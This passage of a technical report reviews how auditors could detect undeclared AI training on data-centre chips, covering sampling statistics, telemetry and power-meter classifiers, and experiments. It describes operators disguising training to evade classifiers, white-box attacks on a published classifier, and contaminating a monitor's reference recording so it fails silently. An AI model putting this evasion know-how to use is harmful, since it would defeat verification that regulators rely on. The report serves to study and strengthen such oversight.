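If the test detects only a share r of the windows that contain a violation, the bound weakens to approximately 3 ÷ (n × r). Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training windows in ordinary testing, which leaves the bound at 0.1%. Its detection rate was as low as 43% against the hardest disguises when it had not been exposed to that kind before, which raises the bound to 0.23% of chip-time, or 2.9 × 10^24 operations. If the test misses every violation, as happened with Kimpson's faulty reference recording, 3,000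 clean windows give no bound.

### False alarms at the scale of a cluster

In practice, some honest windows trigger alarms, which the calculation so far has assumed never happens. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-alarm rate of 3.06% for 30-second windows, and the classifier's overall accuracy is almost the same with five-second windows. At that rate, 3,000 windows from an honest operator would produce about 92 flags. An auditor using this classifier alone would almost never see a sample of that size without flags, and so could not establish the 0.1% bound.

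The share of flags that are real depends on how common violations are. If undeclared training takes up 0.1% of chip-time, the sample contains about 3 windows of it and the auditor gets about 95 flags, of which 3% are real. If a run of 10^26 operations takes up 7.9%, the auditor gets around 320 flags, of which about three quarters are real.

The auditor could rely on the number of flags alone. An honest cluster will usually produce between 73 and 111, so 320 would be strong evidence of a violation, while 95 would not. For the auditor to be 95% sure of noticing the excess, the violation has to take up a little over 1% of chip-time, a bound about ten times worse than with a clean sample. The auditor also needs to know the false-alarm rate very accurately. If the true rate on this cluster's ordinary work were 4%, an honest operator would produce 120 flags and appear to be in violation.

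Testing every 30-second window instead of a sample produces many more false flags. On 100,000 chips, this classifier would test 288 million windows a day and wrongly flag about 8.8 million of them.

A better solution is to follow each flag with a slower, more reliable check. When a seal or camera at a nuclear site shows an anomaly, IAEA inspectors measure the material itself before concluding that someone has removed any. The auditor of a cluster could similarly ask the operator to account for each of the 92 flagged windows, for example by rerunning the recorded work.

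Suppose this second check catches 99% of real violations and wrongly reports a violation in one compliant window in a thousand. The expected number of false accusations then falls from 92 to about 0.09. Together, the two tests detect 98.9% × 99%, or 97.9%, of windows that contain a violation, so if the second check clears all 92 flagged windows, the bound is again about 0.1%. The auditor runs the expensive check on 92 windows instead of 3,000.

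These figures assume that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Another classifier reading the same power data would probably misclassify the same jobs and clear far fewer flags.

### Conditions for the calculations to hold

The operator must not be able to predict the sample. If the auditor records five seconds at the start of every hour, the operator can run permitted work at those moments and lose only 0.14% of its computing time. The chance of detection is then zero, even if the formula gives a higher number. In Shavit's design, the chip has a small probability of saving a record at every clock cycle, so nobody knows in advance when it will save one. The random numbers must also come from a source the operator can neither read nor influence.

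Sampling can be unpredictable without being uniform. *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests that customers worried about tampering with their training data should check the input at every step, since those few blocks would reveal most such attacks. These checks are still unpredictable because the attacker doesn't know which blocks a customer cares about. Targeted checks are an efficient way to find the violation the auditor has in mind, but they put no bound on violations in the rest of the computation.

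The list of chips must be complete, because a random sample supports conclusions only about the list from which the auditor drew it. If the operator had 5,000 chips in addition to the 100,000 it declared, the extra chips could carry out 6.3 × 10^25 operations in a year. That is about 50 times the amount that 3,000 clean windows cannot rule out, and no number of further windows from the declared chips would reveal those operations.

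The records must also be genuine. If the operator can replace the readings from offending chips, the detection rate on those chips is zero. Missing records can weaken the audit nearly as much. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 windows, or 2%, never arrive, and the operator blames a network fault. An auditor who does not trust that explanation has to count all 60 as possible violations, which raises the bound from 0.1% to about 2.5%. An agreement therefore needs to set a rule for missing records in advance.

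Finally, the test must be valid for the work this cluster does. Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rates on machines with up to eight chips, and the jobs they tested did not include serving many users at once, which is a large part of what commercial clusters do. The error rates on a large commercial cluster could be higher or lower.

The meaning of an alarm also depends on the test. When Kimpson tested undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor of declared work was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier of training raised no alarm. Both were correct, since the monitor detects undeclared work and the classifier detects training. An auditor who wants a bound on hidden training but counts the monitor's alarms will accuse operators of training when they may only have run other undeclared work.

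The auditor can check a test by running known jobs on the cluster. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor with the faulty reference flagged only 0.17% of ordinary, undisguised training, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. But when some training was mixed into the data used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor still flagged ordinary training while missing a hidden run, so a control run of ordinary training would not have revealed that fault. If a test catches every one of a set of independent known jobs, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3 divided by the number of jobs. Claiming a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 jobs without a miss.

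### How often to take readings

Within a window, the interval between readings limits which regular cycles the auditor can follow. The auditor needs more than two readings per cycle, so with one reading a second, only cycles longer than two seconds appear correctly.

Faster cycles still appear in the record, but at the wrong speed, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a training run repeats its steps 0.9 times a second and a meter takes a reading every second. The run completes nine tenths of a cycle between readings, so each reading falls one tenth earlier in the cycle than the last. After ten readings the pattern starts again, and the record shows a slow cycle lasting ten seconds. A run with 1.1 steps a second would also produce a ten-second cycle. At exactly one step a second, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the record is flat.

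Training steps often take about a second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated data-centre power at rates of 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second and found that a meter must take at least two readings a second to detect the rhythm of the steps. Each reading must also average the power over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second combines the high and low parts of the cycle, which weakens the measured rhythm about a hundredfold for a run with 0.9 steps a second.

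The window's length sets another limit. Two rhythms are hard to tell apart if their frequencies differ by less than one divided by the window's length. A five-second window can only separate frequencies that are at least about 0.2 cycles a second apart, while a five-minute window can separate frequencies about 0.003 cycles a second apart. Short windows are therefore a poor choice for a test that looks for a precise rhythm.

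Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labeled most five-second windows correctly even with one reading a second, because it doesn't depend on detecting each training step. The auditor should choose the sampling interval and window length to suit the test.

### Why many windows can carry little information

The formulas treat each window as a separate piece of evidence. Windows close together on the same chip usually show the same job, so a second one adds little. Suppose an auditor collects 3,000 windows by picking 30 random moments and recording 100 windows in a row at each. A standard correction for grouped samples is

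effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of windows in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.9, the 3,000 windows are worth about 33 independent ones. If all are clean, the bound is around 9% of chip-time instead of 0.1%. Choosing every window separately avoids this loss, even though work on the cluster still comes in long stretches, because the random choice makes the selections independent.

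A test's errors can be correlated even when the windows are selected independently. Suppose a classifier catches 43% of the windows from disguised training, and the auditor has 50 windows from one disguised run. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 50 is less than one in a trillion. But the classifier could also average 43% by catching every window from some disguised jobs and none from the others. The run then has a 57% chance of going undetected, however many windows the auditor samples. The IAEA glossary makes a similar distinction for measurements, where repetition reduces random error but has no effect on systematic error.

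An auditor can't tell which case applies from a published error rate per window, and also needs to know how the errors were distributed among jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's results come from 26,496 windows, but these belong to only 1,396 runs, and each window shares half its readings with the next. The researchers kept all windows from a run together when they split the data, so the classifier wasn't tested on runs it had seen in training. The amount of independent evidence is still closer to 1,396 observations than to 26,496.

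False alarms can also be concentrated in one workload. A rate of 3% might come from occasional errors across all jobs, or from one unusual inference service that takes up 3% of the cluster's time and always looks like training. In the second case, almost all of the 92 flags would come from that service. The number of flags would then vary more between clusters than the range of 73 to 111 implies, depending on whether a cluster runs such a service. The second check would also take less work, because the auditor could investigate the service once and then confirm that each flagged window belongs to it.

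## Experiments that classify workloads from on-chip readings

What an auditor can conclude from a sample depends on how often the test detects training and how often it misclassifies other work as training. Researchers can measure these rates only by running the test on known jobs and checking its results. It is hard to judge how well the measured rates apply to a cluster whose operator may be trying to deceive the auditor.

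Researchers were identifying programs from hardware readings before anyone proposed doing so for AI governance. Gangwal and colleagues (2019) used performance counters to detect computers that were secretly mining cryptocurrency, a problem that Rahman and Tajdari consider very similar to their own. Gangwal's group expected that miners could evade detection by limiting their mining, though they would lose some profit. Rahman and Tajdari also cite *The MIT Supercloud workload classification challenge* (Tang and colleagues, 2022), which helped to show that readings can distinguish machine learning from other computing when nobody disguises the workload.

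### The main experiment

Rahman and Tajdari, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Virginia, published the first systematic test against disguised training in June 2026. They used nine models of NVIDIA GPU from four generations, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB. They made 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised nearly half of the training runs (421). They count 162 distinct workloads in total, but their figures for the three categories add up to 149 in one place and 152 in another.

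During each run, the researchers recorded the nine NVML readings once a second and split the data into windows, usually 30 seconds long. They calculated 166 features from each window. Most are simple statistics, such as the average power or how much memory use varied. Others describe the pattern over time, such as whether power at one moment resembles power five seconds later.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, learned from labelled examples, to the features. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the window shows training. Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with a fixed weight for each. It reached 89.8% accuracy, while the forest reached 98.2%. The gap suggests that combinations of readings indicate training better than any single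 reading does.

The forest's 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false-alarm rate must include disguised training runs, because they come from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, although Rahman and Tajdari introduce them as a baseline without disguises. When the researchers left out the disguised runs, the forest classified every new run correctly.

That perfect score is hard to reconcile with the false alarms. Nobody disguised the inference or the non-AI work, so all the false alarms came from ordinary jobs, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary jobs should not raise any. The score may be for whole runs, which would hide errors in single windows. Alternatively, fitting the forest on disguised training runs may have made it more likely to mistake real inference for training. In that case, better detection of disguises brings more false alarms, and an auditor would need to know how many more.

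For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose classifying workloads in two steps. The first forest uses all the features to determine whether the work is machine learning. If it is, a second forest classifies it as training or inference using only the shape and rhythm of the readings. Leaving out the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed makes the second forest less likely to learn patterns specific to one chip or model.

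Rahman and Tajdari explain why arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, is not enough on its own to identify training. Training tends to fall within a certain range, but so did 101 of the 286 non-training configurations (35.3%) they checked on one type of H100. Prefill was sometimes almost indistinguishable from training.

### New chips and new jobs

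A classifier's score depends heavily on how closely the test data resemble its training data. The researchers therefore put all the windows from each run in either the training set or the test set. Because the windows overlap, dividing them at random would have put near-copies of many test windows in the forest's training set.

Even so, each workload ran almost nine times on average, so a new run was usually of a workload already in the forest's training examples. To see how the forest handled unfamiliar workloads, Rahman and Tajdari removed one undisguised workload at a time from the examples and tested the forest on it. Average accuracy was 97.6%. For an auditor, this figure is more useful than the perfect score on new runs, because a commercial cluster will run many programs that nobody has recorded.

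The results on unfamiliar chips are better than those on unfamiliar jobs. When trained without any examples from the GPU model being tested, the forest still reached 100% on eight of the nine models. For the ninth, the B200, the paper gives 99.4% in its text and 99.80% in its table. On the laptop chip, the forest did better when trained on the other eight models (100%) than on the laptop chip itself (95.14%). More varied examples seem to have helped more than examples from the same chip. But many of the jobs ran on several GPU models, so this test combined new hardware with mostly familiar jobs.

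Training on examples from a single GPU model is much less reliable. A forest trained on one data-centre chip was consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip was often less than 50% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Rahman and Tajdari do not think this is a problem for governance, because a regulator could collect examples from many chips. But their data cover only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, and they leave tests on AMD and Huawei GPUs and Google TPUs to future work.

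### Five rounds of disguise

In each round that followed, the researchers designed new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier. The table gives the share of disguised training that each version of the classifier detected. The ranges show how that share varied across the disguises within a round.

| Round | Trained on undisguised work only | Version from the previous round | Retrained with examples of the same disguise | Retrained without examples of that disguise |
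|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | – | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | not tested | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

A classifier that identifies ordinary jobs almost perfectly can still fail to detect a disguised one. In the second round, one disguise evaded the original classifier every time. Once the researchers added examples of a disguise to the training data, they detected it every time, but an auditor can't count on having those examples. The last column is the most relevant to an audit because it shows how well the classifier performs when an operator invents a new disguise.

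The average detection rate for an unfamiliar disguise was 95.2% across the 18 families of disguise from the first four rounds, and 92.2% when the two families from the fifth round are included. These averages give every disguise equal weight, as if an operator picked one at random. An operator who could try several in private would choose the one that worked best, and the lowest detection rate for a family in the first four rounds was 59.1%.

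In the fifth round, the researchers assumed that the operator had white-box access, meaning a copy of the round-four classifier to study. Some of the resulting disguises escaped that version 94% of the time. After retraining on other white-box disguises, the classifier detected an average of 87.4% in one family and 42.6% in the other. The second figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only three variants.

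Rahman and Tajdari call white-box access a disaster scenario, comparable to a company infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. But they have released their own classifier, so anyone who wants to defeat that version already has white-box access to it. A regulator could retrain it on secret examples, though states may be reluctant to accept a test they are not allowed to inspect.

Each round also ended with the defender's move, so the 43–87% range describes disguises built against the fourth classifier and tested on the fifth, which no evader had been given to study. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that only more white-box rounds would show whether the classifier gains general resistance or whether an evader with a copy can always defeat it. They still conclude that defenders have a structural advantage. Gargiulo and Kulp read the result more cautiously, as reliable detection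 when the operator is not adversarial.

The researchers calculated the rates in the table only from disguised runs, so none has a matching false-alarm rate. A classifier that labelled everything as training would also score 100%. The overall rate of 3.06% rules out anything that extreme for the pooled classifier, but it doesn't show how many false alarms each retrained version would raise on an honest operator's cluster.

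Rahman and Tajdari got their best results on jobs that used several chips, detecting 99.6 to 100% of them even when the disguise was unfamiliar to the classifier. This is encouraging because any very large training run needs many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The researchers say their classifier learned to recognise this traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips in a server. But NVLink traffic is not among the nine readings, so the classifier can only have picked up its indirect effects, such as those on power or utilisation.

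Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. Training across many servers uses different network equipment and leaves different patterns. They expect such training to remain distinctive but did not test this. They also used only PyTorch for their disguises. An operator who wrote custom programs for the chip would have more control over the readings.

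A consumer smart plug also measured the power of a whole desktop computer during 49 of the workloads. For ordinary jobs, the plug's readings rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt that the GPU reported, so the GPU's own power reading was nearly accurate. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary machine-learning and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts with four of the disguises, because they kept the host processor busy. NVML does not measure the host, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have missed this difference.

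### Does the energy argument hold?

Rahman and Tajdari are optimistic because training adds a backward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as many operations as running the model on them. An operator can move or reduce this extra work, but can't train the model without it. The researchers therefore expect energy readings to become more important as evaders learn to manipulate the other readings.

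The comparison depends on the number of tokens, which NVML does not report. A chip that trains a model on one million tokens performs about as many operations as one that runs inference with the same model on three million. Both chips may draw close to their maximum power, and 30 seconds of power readings don't show how many tokens either one processed.

Counting operations is also a poor guide to energy use during decode. To produce one token, the chip must read all of the model's weights from memory. For a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, that is 16 GB, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds at roughly 3 TB a second. Training on one token requires around six operations per weight, or 48 billion, which takes 0.12 milliseconds at 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Serving a single user can therefore occupy the chip about 40 times as long per token as training does, and will probably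 use more energy. If the chip serves a hundred users at once, they share each reading of the weights, and the energy per token can fall below that of training.

The factor of three is also smaller for some kinds of training. Fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights skips part of the backward pass. In reinforcement learning, the argument applies only to the weight updates, not to generating answers.

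There is some evidence from working data centres that power helps to separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari cite Patel and colleagues (2023), who found that inference used less power than training in Microsoft's Azure cloud. That average is useful, but it gives an auditor little help with an operator who can choose how its chips behave. The second forest in the proposed two-part classifier, which decides between training and inference, doesn't use the absolute level of power. Its success must come mostly from patterns over time, and the energy argument does not guarantee that those patterns will remain when an operator disguises the workload well.

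The argument does imply a limit on what a disguise can achieve over a whole run. A disguise that slows training by 90% makes the run take ten times as long on the same chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such slowdowns would make hidden training uneconomical at the scale of the largest models. There are physical reasons to expect a slowdown of this kind, but they did not publish measured slowdowns for their disguises, so the experiment does not establish how large it would be in practice.

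An auditor could learn more from energy readings by comparing them with the operator's declared workload. If the operator states how many tokens a service processed, and a test run measures the energy per token under similar conditions, the operator would need to explain any energy use well above the expected total. The auditor would need to verify the token count separately, since an inflated count could hide energy used for other work.

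### Learning what one kind of work looks like

Rahman and Tajdari's forest learned from examples of training, inference and other work. A one-class model instead learns from examples of only one kind of work and measures how far a new record is from them. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, applies such a model to high-frequency power readings from a single GPU.

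The verifier in that study was trained only on examples of Llama training runs. It placed training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, close to those examples. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, were further away. BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary. Language models of similar design therefore seem to share a training rhythm, at least on one chip and when nobody tries to disguise the workload.

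The results for ResNet-50 show how the choice of class affects an audit. ResNet-50 was also being trained, but the verifier would not classify it as training because its training examples all came from one type of language model. This is acceptable if the operator has declared a training run for that type of model and the auditor wants to confirm it. If the auditor is searching for hidden training, the verifier will clear any unusual run because its readings will be far from the examples.

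The auditor can instead fit the model to permitted work and flag everything else, as Kimpson's monitor of declared workloads does. This produces more false alarms, because any software update or new customer may make permitted work look different from the examples. When that happens, the auditor has to record new examples.

A classifier given labelled examples of both training and inference can separate those jobs more sharply. It is less reliable on work that resembles neither, because it must still assign one of its labels and may do so with high confidence. An auditor could combine the methods by using the labelled classifier on familiar records and sending records far from all the examples to a person for review.

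### Checking the size of a model

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed readings for a narrower task, telling families of inference work apart. Rahman and Tajdari report that the system reads 24 counters for each kernel and is 87 to 93% accurate. They warn against comparing this with their own 98.2%, because the tasks differ.

The software published with *Wave* can check a claim about a model's size. During decode, the chip loads each layer's weights from memory, so the number of bytes loaded by each matrix multiplication reveals the layer's dimensions. The software searches for a model that would explain the counter readings but contradict the claim, and if it finds one, the claim fails.

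The claim can be a minimum size, which would interest a customer who pays for a large model and suspects that the cloud company is serving a smaller one. It can also be a maximum, which is closer to what a regulator would want to enforce. Xu and colleagues tested minimum sizes with GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of GPU, including the H100. They tested maximum sizes with one undisguised configuration and 13 meant to make the model look smaller. The claimed limits were 25% above or below the true size, so the tests don't show whether the system would detect a smaller discrepancy.

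The slow profiler, Nsight Compute, is an obstacle, but an auditor might need its detailed readings only occasionally, because the minimum-size test records just two generated tokens and uses the second. At the overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% that Rahman and Tajdari report, profiling one token in 10,000 would slow the service by 0.12 to 0.53% on average. Occasional profiling works only if the operator can't switch to a different model when the profiler starts, which is difficult to ensure if the operator controls the software.

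### Checking that a known program ran

An auditor who has the program the operator declared may not need to learn from examples of other workloads. The auditor can instead predict what the counters should show and look for differences. Computer-security researchers have developed this idea to detect attacks on running programs, and an undeclared training program would cause a similar departure from the expected readings.

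*ShadowScope* (2025) compares a GPU's counter readings with a reference recording of the same kernel. One version adds a small checking circuit to the chip. Each processor block collects its own counts, and after a set number of clock cycles, or when the kernel finishes, the hardware stores the timestamped totals and resets the counters. The circuit then compares the totals with the reference without involving the host processor. This would suit an auditor who distrusts the host, but it needs chips with the extra circuit and a clean recording of each permitted kernel.

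Pott, Wilke and colleagues (2026), in *HPCCFA*, avoid recordings by calculating the expected counts from the program itself. Their software divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run together and works out how much each block adds to the counters. It uses only counters that give the same result every time the same code runs, such as the number of instructions completed, and excludes cache misses because they vary from run to run. They tested the method on an ordinary RISC-V processor, not a GPU.

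A protected part of the system saves the counts each time the program hands over control. The checker then looks for a route through the program from the last saved point to the new one that produces exactly the observed counts. If none exists, the program must have done something it should not have.

This method is designed never to reject a valid run, which is useful to an auditor with millions of windows to check. All its errors are missed violations. Pott and colleagues found that it worked well for short or simple stretches of code but detected few violations in long, complex ones. A long stretch has many possible routes, so a forbidden route is more likely to produce the same counts as a permitted one. Saving the counts more often keeps the stretches short and improves detection, but slows the program.

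This method would be less precise on GPUs, because warps that wait for data can change the number of instructions between two honest runs. Pott and colleagues accept any number of loop iterations as valid. That rule would prevent false alarms from waiting warps, but it would also give a dishonest program more ways to match the expected totals.

Recording the route directly removes this ambiguity but adds more overhead. *WarpGuard* (2026) follows a program across the host processor and the GPU, using NVBit for the GPU part. On one benchmark that produced 2.52 billion records from the GPU, the overhead was 9.3 times when it recorded every block of instructions and 1.3 times when it recorded only functions, which are larger units of code. An auditor might accept the function-only record for checking which declared functions ran, since a hidden training job would normally need functions that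 an inference service does not have.

### From test results to an audit

Some of the published figures depend on the mix of jobs in the test. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 97.39% of the windows that the forest labelled as training were training, but their error rates imply that training made up about 54% of all windows. On a cluster where training is rare, a much smaller share of the training labels would be correct, so an auditor should start from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate instead.

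Those two rates can also change. The experiment took about 65 hours for 1,404 runs, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. Much of the record therefore comes from the start of a job, and some of the features describe how memory use changes during the first 30 seconds. A random window from a run that lasts months will almost never include its start. The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would do better or worse in the middle of such a run.

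Better evidence requires labelled records from large clusters. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the leading AI companies have runs of the right size but probably won't share the labels, while independent researchers can label their runs but have too few chips. The essay proposes starting with publicly funded projects. Switzerland's Alps cluster, for example, has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips and trained Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public.

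Researchers could use records from such clusters to measure how often a classifier raises false alarms on months of ordinary work, including services with many simultaneous users, and to test whether it recognises undisguised training on thousands of chips. The records would be much less useful for studying disguised training, because operators who volunteer them have no reason to hide anything. To test detection of disguised training, researchers would have to run disguised jobs on a large cluster themselves, while a separate team operated the classifier without knowing in advance what each job was.

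## Experiments and simulations with external power meters

An operator that controls its chips' software can fake the readings that most of the classifiers described so far depend on. It can't fake readings from a sealed meter that the auditor owns, because those readings never pass through the chip or its software. To change what the meter records, the operator has to change what the chips do, which usually slows their work.

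Gargiulo and Kulp expect that protecting the meter itself will require tamper-resistant parts, access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Even then, the operator controls everything behind the meter, including the power supplies and any batteries between the meter and the chips.

The experiments below measured the current of a single GPU. The results for a whole data centre come from a simulation.

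### One GPU's supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current. The probe responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 Hz, so it doesn't detect steady current and can't measure the chip's total energy use. It can still reveal slower patterns, such as a training step that repeats every second, because the fast fluctuations grow and shrink with them.

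The dataset contains 930 five-second traces from one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. Of these, 680 come from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 traces cover 25 kinds of non-AI activity, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and idling.

Their classifier uses two random forests in sequence, like the one Rahman and Tajdari proposed. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and none depends on the signal's overall strength. On models absent from its training data, the classifier was 97% accurate. Always answering "training" would have been 55% accurate.

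The classifier needed far fewer than ten million readings a second. Almost all of the signal's power lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate to 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. At two bytes per reading, the lower rate produces 76 kilobytes a second instead of 20 megabytes. For 100,000 chips, that is still about 660 terabytes a day, around a thousand times as much data as the nine NVML readings, so an auditor would probably keep only a random sample of windows.

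The 97% figure may not carry over to a commercial cluster. The optimizer update stands out in the current more than any other part of training, and the researchers made sure every training trace contained at least one complete update. If a large run took longer than five seconds per update, some windows would contain none. The inference traces contained only forward passes similar to prefill, with no decode, although a real service does both.

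Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 more traces of training that they had disguised in four ways. The table gives the detection rates, as 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| | Classifier fitted to ordinary work only | Classifier also fitted to the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Hardest disguise, with an extra check | 90–100% | 98–100% |

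The extra check looks for the brief dip in current that an optimizer update leaves. This dip hardly affects the forests because their features summarise all five seconds. The researchers set the check's threshold so that it raised no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69% in the four models with reported slowdowns, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips. These figures supply some of the evidence missing from Rahman and Tajdari's argument that hiding takes substantial resources.

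Gargiulo and Kulp's suggestion that the probe makes disguises harder to carry out is less clearly supported. Their hardest disguise resembles the one that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 42.6% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp report a higher detection rate, but they describe their attacks as a first, limited set, whereas Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader a copy of the classifier. The higher rate could come from the better probe or from the weaker attack.

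### A model fitted only to declared work

Kimpson used the same type of chip and probe to build a monitor that needs no examples of training workloads. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 longer runs instead of short, separate traces. All the AI runs used a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idle time.

The monitor is an isolation forest, a one-class model made of 500 trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the recorded windows of declared work at random values. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so the fewer splits a new window takes, the higher its score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a second recording of declared work from another day.

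This model flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. The false-alarm rates are the stronger evidence, because Kimpson had already measured the detection rates on development data before scoring the test day.

For continuous monitoring, the software checks a new five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of the last five windows look unusual. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The software detected all of them, although 47 began while an earlier alarm was still on. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

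The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served a model for only 0.475. It raised no false alarms while the chip was serving the model, but so short a recording is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip (3 ÷ 0.475). At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour. Much longer recordings of busy chips are needed to show whether inspectors could handle the real number.

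The margin between permitted and hidden work was also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training windows between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold of 0.629 came from only one short run each of decode and idle. Resampling those runs gave thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641, and the top of that range is close to 0.658, the lowest score of the best-hidden run.

### When the reference recording is wrong

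The monitor can only be as good as its recordings of declared work, which the auditor has to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. In one test of a loud failure, the recordings contained decode but no idle time, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the auditor can see that something is wrong.

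If the recording used to set the alarm threshold contains training, the monitor can fail without any visible sign. Kimpson added windows of training to the 340 windows in this recording, and 18 were enough for the monitor to miss the best-hidden run completely. The threshold is set so that 5% of the windows score above it, so once training makes up 5% of the recording, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. Nothing looks wrong, because the monitor then raises even fewer alarms on declared work than before.

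Training workloads have a similar effect when they appear in the other part of the reference, the windows from which the model learns what declared work looks like. When full fine-tuning and other honest training made up 7% of those windows, the monitor flagged no part of a new fine-tuning run.

Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recording and make sure no training can run during it. Nuclear warhead inspectors who compare weapons with a template have a similar problem, because they must first establish that the template is a genuine warhead. The reference recording should also cover several days. A reference made from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of windows from the rest of its own run. Control runs should use training jobs that resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden job might.

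A classifier fitted to data from elsewhere doesn't depend on the operator's recordings, but it can misclassify honest work of a kind missing from that data. Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's forest classifiers to their published traces and tested them on the new recordings. The version fitted without disguised examples flagged only 2.4% of declared prefill as training, but missed one of three hidden training runs entirely. The version fitted with disguised examples caught all three runs, but also flagged every window of declared prefill as training.

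This result is only a rough warning, because the refitted classifier reached 91% accuracy on the original traces instead of 97%. But it answers a question that Rahman and Tajdari's results left open, by showing that training a classifier to recognise disguises can make it wrongly flag an honest operator. The declared-work monitor avoids this mistake as long as its reference contains every permitted job. Nobody knows yet how practical a reference that complete would be for a company that serves dozens of models to changing numbers of users, since Kimpson tested only one small model.

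### Following the rhythm of a whole data centre

Kimpson and colleagues studied what an auditor could learn from one slow meter at the building's power input, because clamping a probe to every GPU would be intrusive. They had no measurements from a suitable data centre, so they generated the power records with a computer model. The training part of the model comes from Ko and Zhu, who developed it to study how AI affects power grids. Ko and Zhu based it on published measurements, in which power drops by around 30% during the communication part of each roughly one-second training cycle. They could not test it quantitatively because companies keep facility-scale measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measured power.

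A large training run should be easier to detect at the building's power input than one would expect from measurements of a single chip. On one A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, the training step changed the power by only about 0.4%, because a single chip never pauses to communicate with others. In a large run, thousands of chips pause together, so their drops in power add up.

In the simulated data centre, one main job has 90% of the peak AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The auditor wants to know whether the main job is inference, as declared, or training. In real training, the rhythm of the power draw drifts, because a single hot GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. This drift makes the obvious method, looking for a strong rhythm at one fixed frequency, less reliable.

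The researchers therefore use a tracker that follows the rhythm as it changes. Similar methods are common in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. The tracker cuts a five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then divides each strength by the frame's median and takes the natural logarithm, so a typical frequency scores about 0 and one 7.4 times as strong as the median scores 2.

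Next, the tracker looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The path earns the scores of the frequencies it visits and loses one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency. Its final score is

V = (sum of scores − number of steps) ÷ number of frames.

Suppose a strong rhythm moves up by one step and scores 2 in the next frame. A path that follows it gains 2 − 1 = 1 point after the penalty for moving, while a path that stays at the old frequency gains about 0, so the best path follows the rhythm. Inference has no lasting rhythm to follow. A path can still jump between chance peaks, but the penalties cancel much of the gain.

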